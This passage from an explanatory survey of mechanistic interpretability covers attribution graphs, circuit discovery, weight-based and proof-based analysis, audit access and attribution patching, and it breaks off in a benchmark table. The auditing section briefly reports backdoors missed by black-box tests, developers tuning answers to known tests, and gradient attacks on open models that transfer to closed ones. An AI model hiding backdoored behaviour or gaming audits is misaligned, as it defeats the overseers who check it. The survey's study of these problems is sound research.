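Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ is the list of feature activations and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives the *replacement model*. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. This figure does not describe ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded trivial cases by testing only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in the predicted outputs also accumulate from layer to layer.

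To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local replacement model*. At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real and the predicted MLP output. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the denominators that the model uses to rescale its activations. Both keep the values they had on this prompt. The corrections guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that its mechanism is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

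Freezing these parts makes the direct effects between features linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. A source with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1 to the target's input. The incoming edges add up to the target's whole input before the threshold. Some of them come from *error nodes*, which stand for the corrections. An error node affects later features but has no incoming edges, so the researchers cannot trace where its contribution came from. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

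The graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel paths. One computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the sum's size, and together they produce 95. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations of the features for a final 6. The model answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit and ends as 9 + 9 would. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would make the answer 92. The experiment supports the separation into paths, but the graph did not predict the exact answer in the second test.

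In a broader test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse over many layers.

Freezing attention also leaves out part of the mechanism. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the answer but not why the model attended to it, which is the interesting step. Error nodes can also hide what caused an output. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

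### One prompt: query circuits

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, avoid the replacement model and search for a circuit in the original model that accounts for its answer to one prompt. The usual faithfulness score is unstable for single prompts because its denominator, the difference between the model's results on the clean and corrupted prompts, can be close to zero. One of their circuits scored 215% although its result was nowhere near the model's. They use a bounded score instead:

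NDF = 1 − min( |L_model − L_circuit| / |L_model − L_corrupted| , 1 )

L measures performance, for example the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The score is 1 if the circuit's performance exactly matches the model's, and 0 if it differs from the model's by at least the gap in L between the clean and corrupted prompts.

Standard methods for finding circuits worked poorly on single prompts. Wu and Barez therefore wrote nine paraphrases of each question, found a circuit for the original and each paraphrase, and kept the circuit that scored best on the original. For multiple-choice exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 connections, 1.3% of the total, scored 0.6 on average. The standard method needed about 200,000 connections to match that score.

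Choosing the best of ten circuits makes a high score more likely to be a coincidence. Wu and Barez examined this for one indirect object prompt. Of the 500 connections in each circuit, 66 appeared in every circuit, including one for the task as a whole, which suggests that the circuits share a small core. In a separate experiment on gender bias, removing gender-related features found in the best-scoring circuit reduced the bias more than removing those found in the worst-scoring one, so the score does carry some information about which parts of the model matter.

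### One task: clusters of circuits

Wang and colleagues described one circuit for the whole indirect object task. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly. Their 3,000 prompts combined 15 wordings with two orders of the names. The correct name comes first in the pair in some prompts, such as "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", and second in others, such as "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

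Franco and colleagues' method starts with the components that raise the logit of the correct name and works backwards. For each attention head and the token it attends to, the method looks for a small set of signals from earlier components without which the head would attend to that token much less. This explains why heads attend where they do, which attribution graphs leave out. They then measured how many parts each pair of circuits shared and grouped similar circuits.

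No single circuit was found in any of the three models, but the circuits formed a small number of clusters. They clustered by the order of the names in GPT-2 small and by the wording in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design. Both factors had only a weak influence in Gemma-2 2B.

In GPT-2 small, the difference is in how the model recognises the correct name. When that name comes second, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and a name mover head responds to the mark. When it comes first, this mark doesn't help, and the same name mover relies on more general signals about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals. In an automatic check, such descriptions fit better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma.

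The number of circuits also depends on how finely the researcher compares them. Franco and colleagues found the sharpest clusters when they compared the signals passed between components, and weaker ones when they compared only the heads or the connections. Wang and colleagues' account of which heads do what can therefore hold for both name orders even if the heads use different information in each. A later version of the study, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reports a similar pattern across four languages, where the model reuses components but the signals are often specific to one language.

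A high faithfulness score does not show that a task has only one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) demonstrated this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box, in one dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored −0.17 for faithfulness on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as well as the separate circuits. Nearly all its connections were also in at least one of those circuits. The usual procedure averages each connection's importance over the whole dataset before selecting a circuit, so it hides differences between groups of examples, much as an average SHAP value does.

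Rai and colleagues then compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as prompts with two people and prompts with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits transferred, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other, and in 7 neither did. In an extreme case, the box task in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object mentioned had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. For completing repeated sequences, however, all nine pairs transferred in both directions. Researchers therefore have to test, for each task, whether a circuit covers all of it.

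### Reading connections from the weights

A network's weights are the same for every input, so an explanation based on them alone would be fully global. Transcoders make part of this possible. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, point out that the direct connection between two transcoder features stays constant across inputs. Ameisen and colleagues call it a virtual weight. It is the dot product of the direction that the source feature writes to the residual stream and the direction that the target feature reads:

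V(s→t) = (sum of the directions that s writes before t's layer) · (direction that t reads)

The main difficulty is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, and few of their directions are exactly at right angles, so almost every pair has some connection. A feature for opera and a feature for tax law might have a large virtual weight between them, but if they are never active together, that weight never affects the model's behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that leads the model to name a game, many had no clear relation to games.

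They reduced the problem by taking into account how often features are active together:

adjusted weight = V(s→t) · E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ]

E is an average over a large sample of text. The opera and tax features would get an adjusted weight of zero. The adjustment made the list for the game feature much easier to interpret, but it makes the result depend on the chosen text. It also handles inhibition badly, because if one feature reliably prevents another from activating, the two are never active together and the adjustment deletes their connection.

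Another remedy is to study a narrow domain. Among features active on sums of two numbers below 100, most connections made sense. Features for numbers ending in 5, for example, received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Virtual weights still leave out everything that passes through attention. Ge and colleagues can include the information that attention moves between tokens, but only after fixing the attention pattern for a given input.

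### Proofs over all inputs

A proof can extend a finding beyond the inputs that researchers have tested experimentally. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings from one input to a bounded neighbourhood around it by calculating limits on how an attention head can behave there. The calculations show that some heads that look alike on one input behave quite differently across the neighbourhood.

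In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers over every possible input. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible input sequences.

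In all the networks, the head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this structure to avoid checking every sequence. To prove that a network answers (12, 7, 30, 5) correctly, for instance, it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers and the same maximum and last number, such as (12, 12, 30, 5) and (7, 7, 30, 5). Shorter proofs simplify the network further, for example by treating attention as if it depended only on the size of each number, but they have to assume that whatever the simplification leaves out takes its worst possible value.

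| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the full mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Running the network on every sequence gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. Using the mechanistic analysis cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Cutting the computation by a further factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length, networks that matched the simplified mechanism more closely had better guarantees, so the guarantee also measures the quality of the explanation.

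These results are global in a sense that no attribution graph is, but the approach scales poorly. The computation required for the proof in the second row grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. For the same network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, the proof would require nearly 500 million times as much computation. Gross and colleagues identify compounding errors as a key obstacle. A single simplification of the attention calculation caused only a small error. When they simplified each matrix in that calculation separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, and the guarantee became worthless. Such errors have more opportunities to accumulate in networks with more layers.

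*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later researchers have obtained meaningful bounds for modular addition and for more general group operations. The researchers wrote the proofs of these bounds by hand, and the paper calls this handwork the key bottleneck for larger models. It proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but has features that span several layers.

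Gross and colleagues also suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, now works on such estimates, aiming to predict a network's average output from its weights at least as efficiently as by running the network on random inputs. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside review, credits ARC with one concrete result, for MLPs with random weights, which have learned no mechanism. Trained networks are harder to predict this way. ARC writes in *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, that matching random sampling on a 432-parameter network would be "a major research breakthrough".

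## What is gained and lost by depending on one model's internals?

A circuit or a compact proof describes one network's weights, so another network with the same outputs may need a different description. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP don't distinguish between two such networks, because they are designed to explain only how a model's outputs depend on its inputs.

### Implementation invariance

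Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input, however differently they are built. Their proposed axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give such networks identical scores. They reason that attribution divides responsibility for the output among the input features, a task that does not involve the network's internals. Training can also produce different weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point, and they consider it undesirable for the scores to depend on which weights training happened to reach.

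Gradients, integrated gradients and LIME all satisfy the axiom, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SHAP to the list. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it because they pass contributions back through the layers by rules that depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two functions:

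f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input, and both output 1 at (3, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f but 2 and −1 for g, because the two networks subtract the constant 1 in different layers.

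According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, scores that violate the axiom may carry information about a network's architecture. Mechanistic researchers look for this kind of information, which attribution researchers treat as contamination. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address the logic a network uses.

### Three networks that compute AND

Three small networks show what the axiom discards. Each has one hidden ReLU unit, and B and C also send part of the input straight to the output:

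A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

C = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

On binary inputs, all three networks compute AND, outputting 1 at (1, 1) and 0 otherwise. With (0, 0) as the baseline, SHAP therefore gives each of the two inputs a score of 0.5 at (1, 1) in every network.

| Network | Output at (0.5, 0.5) | Binary input that activates the hidden unit | Output with the hidden unit set to zero |
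|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | (1, 0) | x₁ |
| C | 0 | (0, 0) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |

More queries can distinguish A from B. B outputs the smaller of its two inputs, so a single query at (0.5, 0.5) is enough. SHAP also distinguishes the networks if the analyst explains the output at that point instead. Both scores are then 0 for A and 0.25 for B.

A and C give the same output on every input, so no query can tell them apart. When x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, C's hidden unit is inactive and the output equals the first term. Otherwise, the hidden unit exactly cancels the first term. Every method that satisfies implementation invariance therefore gives the two networks the same scores. But a researcher with white-box access can tell them apart with one recording, because the hidden unit's activation at (1, 1) is 1 in A and 0 in C. Setting the unit to zero makes A output 0 on every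 input, while C still answers correctly at (1, 1) but outputs −1 at (0, 0).

The difference between A and C affects their behaviour only if someone alters them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes both networks by gradient descent on one new example, with a target output of 1 at (0, 0). A's hidden unit is inactive on that input, so all of A's gradients are zero and A stays the same. C's hidden unit is active, so the fine-tuning raises C's output. The networks now behave differently, although no test of their outputs before the fine-tuning could have told them apart.

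Nobody can query a language model on every possible input, so auditors usually worry about a difference like the one between A and B, which would show up on an input nobody has tried. Internal access can help here too, because anyone who reads B's formula can work out its output at (0.5, 0.5) without running it.

He and colleagues constructed a less obvious pair of systems. In one, four noisy units feed back into each other, and the other is a chain that passes signals in one direction. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, both systems give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of such tests can tell them apart. If the experimenter also records one internal unit, the evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, or about four trials if all four units are recorded. The systems are equivalent only at that delay, so tests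 with a different delay might also tell them apart.

Access to only part of a system can leave similar gaps in what we know about it. He and colleagues measured integrated information, which describes how much a system's parts work as a whole. When they left one of four units unrecorded, the data were compatible with values from 0 to 1.13 bits, almost the full range possible for a system of that size.

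### The cost of each new model

SHAP works on language models and decision trees alike, and on closed commercial models if the analyst can reduce their replies to a number.

Mechanistic researchers need a model's weights and usually have to build new tools for each model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) describes the current practice of training separate sparse autoencoders for every model and then labelling their features. Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, has millions of features that need automatically written descriptions.

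Testing a circuit takes more computation. In experiments by He and colleagues, confirming that a given number of attention heads was enough for a task took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Establishing that no pair of heads in a model was enough took 100,000 to 300,000, because they had to rule out every pair. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that most direct work on circuits covers models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

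In the blog post *a case for model agnostic interpretability*, Jessica Rumbelow raises the longer-term concern that dangerous AI might have an architecture to which today's mechanistic tools do not transfer. The work invested in those tools would then be of little use, but methods that only change inputs and observe outputs would still apply, whether the system was a neural network or "a set of water filled pipes". Rumbelow says the strength of the argument depends on how hard existing tools would be to adapt and how likely such a change of architecture is, and she is quite uncertain about the second.

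One commenter on the post objected that a method need not be black-box to work on new architectures. Integrated gradients, for example, works on any network with usable derivatives. Similarly, researchers can use much of the mechanistic toolkit, including activation patching and sparse autoencoders, on any network whose activations they can record. The procedures carry over more easily than the findings, which researchers have to establish again for each model. Another commenter doubted that anyone can state useful properties of very general models. SHAP avoids that difficulty because it describes only one model's outputs and doesn't explain how the model works.

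### What access do outside auditors need?

For anyone outside the company that built a model, the choice of method depends first on access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. It applies to any kind of model and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. Auditors can easily query the actual system many times and see how it behaves on inputs they choose.

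In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) accept that queries are useful but argue that they leave too much unexamined. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so black-box tests have missed backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) and other rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

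Black-box auditors also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, they may be unable to tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the reply. The difference matters if the developer later removes the filter or sells the model without it, though not for judging the product as sold.

White-box access allows several kinds of test that queries do not:

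- Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-based attacks on open models, which also worked on the closed ones.
- They can fine-tune the model to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.
- They can examine what information the model represents. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot flatters users according to their politics. If no classifier could recover a user's politics from the model's activations, the model would have no basis for treating conservatives and liberals differently.

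The last test would be strong evidence if it succeeded, but it rarely will. A language model given the statement "I'm a conservative" very likely represents that fact somewhere, since answering the user may require it. Finding the information does not prove flattery. In the mortgage experiment, the signal for race was present even though both groups were approved equally often. An auditor who doesn't find the information also has to show that a better classifier would not have found it.

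Much of the case for white-box access therefore rests on attacks and fine-tuning, which do not require understanding the model's mechanism. Casper and colleagues say scaling up thorough mechanistic analysis is still an open challenge. They also list gradient-based attribution as a benefit of white-box access. However, the impossibility theorem applies to integrated gradients as well as SHAP, so access to gradients alone does not make attribution scores reliable.

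Developers worry that outsiders could leak a model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest ways of giving auditors internal access without letting them take a copy:

- An auditor could send analysis programs to the developer's servers and receive only the results. The auditor might first write and test the programs on a mock version of the model. The developer would have to check what the results reveal, because some combinations of weights and activations would allow someone to reconstruct the weights.
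- Auditors could work at the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
- Contracts and law could impose duties of confidentiality and independence, as they do for financial auditors.

Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that developers had publicly acknowledged giving external auditors only black-box access and limited documentation. Open-weight models do not have this restriction. But even with the full weights, He and colleagues had to sample prompts because there are too many to test them all.

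### Do circuits recur in other models?

If findings carried over from one model to another, researchers would not have to repeat this work for each model, and auditors could learn something about closed models from work on open ones. Sawant and Krejčí call this premise the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They say that without it, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed. That is fair for a general science of these models but too pessimistic about audits, because an auditor who examines one model does not need the findings to hold for others. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models during training, notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium or in a copy trained from another random seed.

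In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the random seed. They trained 26 varieties of small transformer, most of them 50 times each and those the size of GPT-2 small 5 times each. For each attention head in one copy, they searched the same layer of every other copy for the head with the most similar attention pattern, then averaged the similarities. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth.

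Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models and on longer prompts. The matching procedure may explain part of this pattern. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled other heads in their own layer, so a close match there is easier to find and is weaker evidence that a specific head recurs. Bali and colleagues made the heads of deeper models more stable by training with AdamW, an optimiser that handles weight decay separately, with almost no change in how accurately the models predicted text.

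The residual stream appeared much more stable than the heads. However, the researchers measured the stream's stability with centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations and ignores rotations. The two results therefore cannot be compared directly. They still suggest that separately trained networks can represent similar information even when their heads divide the work differently.

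Other work finds regularities at a coarser level than the individual head. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how copies of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, learn to work out the meaning of ambiguous words. This ability developed in much the same way for every seed, but the layer containing the key heads varied. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) followed heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of Pythia. These heads developed on a consistent schedule across seeds, and the schedules of different sizes were highly correlated. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports striking similarities in the large-scale structure of four copies of a small model, but it examined only one copy closely.

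Training repeatedly produces simple operations such as attending to the preceding token, which is unsurprising because they are useful for many tasks. The evidence that whole circuits recur is more mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which found that the algorithm for picking the right name stayed stable across model sizes and stages of training, while the components that carried it out changed.

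He and colleagues found differences even within one family of models. Three models recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads to carry the answer, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters each needed three. These counts depend on a threshold. A set of heads qualified only if transplanting its activations changed the answer more than 90% of the time, so a small difference in success rate could change the count.

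Differences between architectures may be larger. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for composed tasks differed between three architectures with about 1 billion parameters. It warns that if the same is true of the largest models, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4, so each model would need its own analysis. The experiments did not include models of that size.

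### Predicting a larger model's circuit

Shao and colleagues tested whether a circuit in a small model can at least help to find one in a larger model. They first gave each attention head and MLP layer of the small model an importance score for a task. They then trained a matrix W to convert the list of scores s into scores for the larger model's components:

ŝ = sW

W maps 528 component scores from Llama-3 1B to 700 predicted scores for Llama-3 3B. During training, if a component of the larger model has a high predicted score, the software keeps its activation close to normal. It moves the other components' activations towards their values on a corrupted prompt. It adjusts W until the larger model's output is close to normal, with a penalty for keeping too many components.

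The researchers measured faithfulness over circuits of many sizes and combined the results into one number. A random matrix scored 0.25 on average over six tasks. Circuits found directly in the 3B model scored 0.38, and circuits predicted for a task they had not used to train W scored 0.44. When they scrambled the small model's scores, the average was only about 0.30, so the small model's circuit contributed useful information.

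For four of the six tasks, W was trained on a close relative of the task left out, such as subtraction when the test was addition. The other two tasks, indirect object identification and multiple choice, are a better test of generalisation. The predicted circuits scored 0.31 and 0.48 on these, about the same as circuits found directly, which scored 0.28 and 0.47. Transfer was weaker when the models differed more in size, and much weaker in the Qwen-2.5 family. Training W requires interventions on the larger model's activations, so the method can save work on later tasks but still requires white-box access.

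### Do internal features recur?

Comparing the internal features of two models is difficult because sparse autoencoders give inconsistent results even on one model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between seeds. So two models may represent much the same things even if their autoencoders share few features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break down activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

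Two networks can also represent the same features in different directions. Suppose one uses (1, 0) for debt and (0, 1) for income, and the other uses (0, 1) for debt and (−1, 0) for income. Turning the first pair by 90 degrees gives the second. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained copies of a network learn the same features up to a rotation like this one, based on experiments with a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M. If that is right, a direction found in one copy could be used in another, but only after someone has recorded activations from both and worked out the rotation.

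Ognev and colleagues tried to create one set of features shared by four models from different families, each with about 1 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its activations into strengths for the shared features, and its own decoder, which converts the strengths back into activations. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers compared activations at points where all four had read the same text.

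The shared autoencoder accounted for 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for autoencoders trained separately for each model. Reconstructing one model's activations from another model's feature strengths recovered 73% to 79% of the variation. The models' predictions changed somewhat more when the shared autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the real activations than when the separate autoencoders' reconstructions did.

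These results do not show that the models would have the same features if researchers studied them independently, because training rewarded the autoencoder for making one model's feature strengths reconstruct the others' activations and forced all four models to use the same active features at every step. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested. The training objective did not include the accuracy of feature descriptions, but descriptions of the shared features were about as accurate as those of features from separate autoencoders. This comparison included only descriptions that passed a test of clarity.

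A shared dictionary could still save much of the work of labelling features. Ognev and colleagues added new models without changing the existing features or their descriptions, by training only a new encoder and decoder for each model. This training requires the new model's activations, so an outside auditor could not use the existing descriptions on a closed model without the developer's cooperation.

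## Why do mechanistic researchers use attribution methods inside the model?

To find a circuit in a new model, researchers have to work out which of its parts matter. With activation patching, they replace a part's activation and run the model again for each part they test. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small, and larger models have many more. Attribution methods can estimate the effects of all these replacements at once. Their mathematics applies to any number the network computes, so researchers can score an internal activation as if it were an input feature.

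### Attribution patching

Suppose the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to" instead. The output measure m is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method of that name, which estimates how much m would change if a researcher patched a clean activation into the corrupted run.

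The method treats m as a function of the activation a, with the rest of the corrupted run held fixed. A first-order Taylor approximation, which extends a function along its slope at one point, gives

m(a_clean) ≈ m(a_corrupted) + (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

Researchers therefore estimate the effect of the patch by multiplying the difference in activation by the gradient of the output measure in the corrupted run. If an activation is 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the clean run, and the gradient is 3, the estimate is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. When a component's output is a list of numbers, researchers do this for each number and add the results.

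Attribution patching gets all the activations from one run on each of the two prompts and all the gradients from one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a run, so the total is equivalent to about four runs. Nanda compares this with patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The model has 1,200 heads, so that takes 120,000 runs, or about 30,000 times as much compute. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could patch whole layers first and subdivide only those that matter.

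Hanna and colleagues point out that the formula is essentially gradient × input, an older method for scoring input tokens, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a version for connections between components, multiplies the difference in one component's output by the gradient at the input of a later component. Syed, Rager and Conmy report in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that EAP outperformed all existing automatic methods of finding circuits.

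### Saturation and other failures

The approximation, like plain gradients on inputs, fails when the slope at one point does not accurately predict the whole change. Suppose m = min(a, 1), and a is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The true difference in m is 1, but the gradient in the clean run gives an estimate of 0 and the gradient in the corrupted run gives 2.

Nanda considers overestimates less of a problem than underestimates. A researcher who then patches the highest-scoring components will find out if one of them has little effect, but may never test a component that wrongly scored zero. Taking the gradient in the corrupted run does not always prevent these false zeros, because a function can be flat there too. For example, a head may pay almost no attention to a token in the corrupted run and nearly all its attention to it in the clean run, so that the gradient is close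 to zero in both.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for attention heads and most layers, but poor for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream. The residual stream estimates are poor partly because the model rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer. Lengthening the stream vector without changing its direction therefore changes nothing downstream, so the gradient in that direction is zero. This hardly affects the estimate for a patch to one head, which is a small part of the stream, but it distorts the estimate for a patch that replaces the entire stream.

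Attribution patching, like activation patching of one component at a time, misses components that work only in combination. If the metric is m = a₁ × a₂ and both activations are 0 in the corrupted run, both gradients are 0, so both components get a score of 0.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways that attribution patching misses important components, and modified the method to reduce both. They recommend using the modified method as a filter before activation patching, and give a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected.

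### Integrated gradients between two prompts

Integrated gradients solves the flat-slope problem for inputs by averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline. Hanna and colleagues apply the same idea to connections in EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). They run the model on blends of the two prompts' embeddings and average the gradients:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/n) Σₖ₌₁ⁿ ∂L(x′ + (k/n)(x − x′)) / ∂(input of v)

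Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of component u for those prompts, and L is the negative of the output measure. Hanna and colleagues use n = 5 blends.

In the min(a, 1) example, suppose a rises in proportion to the blend, so its five values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients of m are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and average 0.4. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. In a real network, an activation need not rise in proportion to the blend, so the scores need not add up to the total change the way input scores do. A variant blends the activations instead of the embeddings, but the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

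Averaging also lets researchers use a more general output measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from their original values. On the clean prompt, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and plain EAP would score every connection as zero. Averaging avoids this problem because the blended prompts have usable gradients.

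Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. In one, the model had to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, and the corrupted prompt replaced "keys" with "key". They built a circuit from each method's scores. To measure its faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt and compared the outputs with the full model's. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, though circuits based on actual patching sometimes beat both. The EAP and EAP-IG circuits shared most of their components with the patching circuits but differed in faithfulness, so a circuit with nearly the right components can still fail to reproduce the behaviour.

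Mechanistic researchers have reason to use integrated gradients even though the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers the method. The theorem is about users who want to know what happens near the current input, while the score depends on a distant baseline. A mechanistic researcher wants to know what happens when an activation changes to its value on the other prompt, which is the change that the score estimates. The researcher can also check the estimate by making that replacement.

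### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It uses four open-weight models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted counterpart, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

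One half of the benchmark is about locating circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections, and the software builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. The faithfulness f of a circuit compares outputs only. It is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with every component replaced, and 1 if its logit difference equals the full model's. Mueller and colleagues combine the results in two ways:

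- The *circuit performance ratio* is the average of f over all circuit sizes. It rewards circuits that favour the correct answer, even if they do so more strongly than the model.
- The *circuit–model distance* is the average of |1 − f|. It rewards circuits that match the model, including any parts that work against the correct answer, and 0 is the best score.

They also trained a small model to use a known circuit, so they could check the rankings against that circuit. The last column of the table gives those results, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The other columns give the circuit–model distance.

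| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
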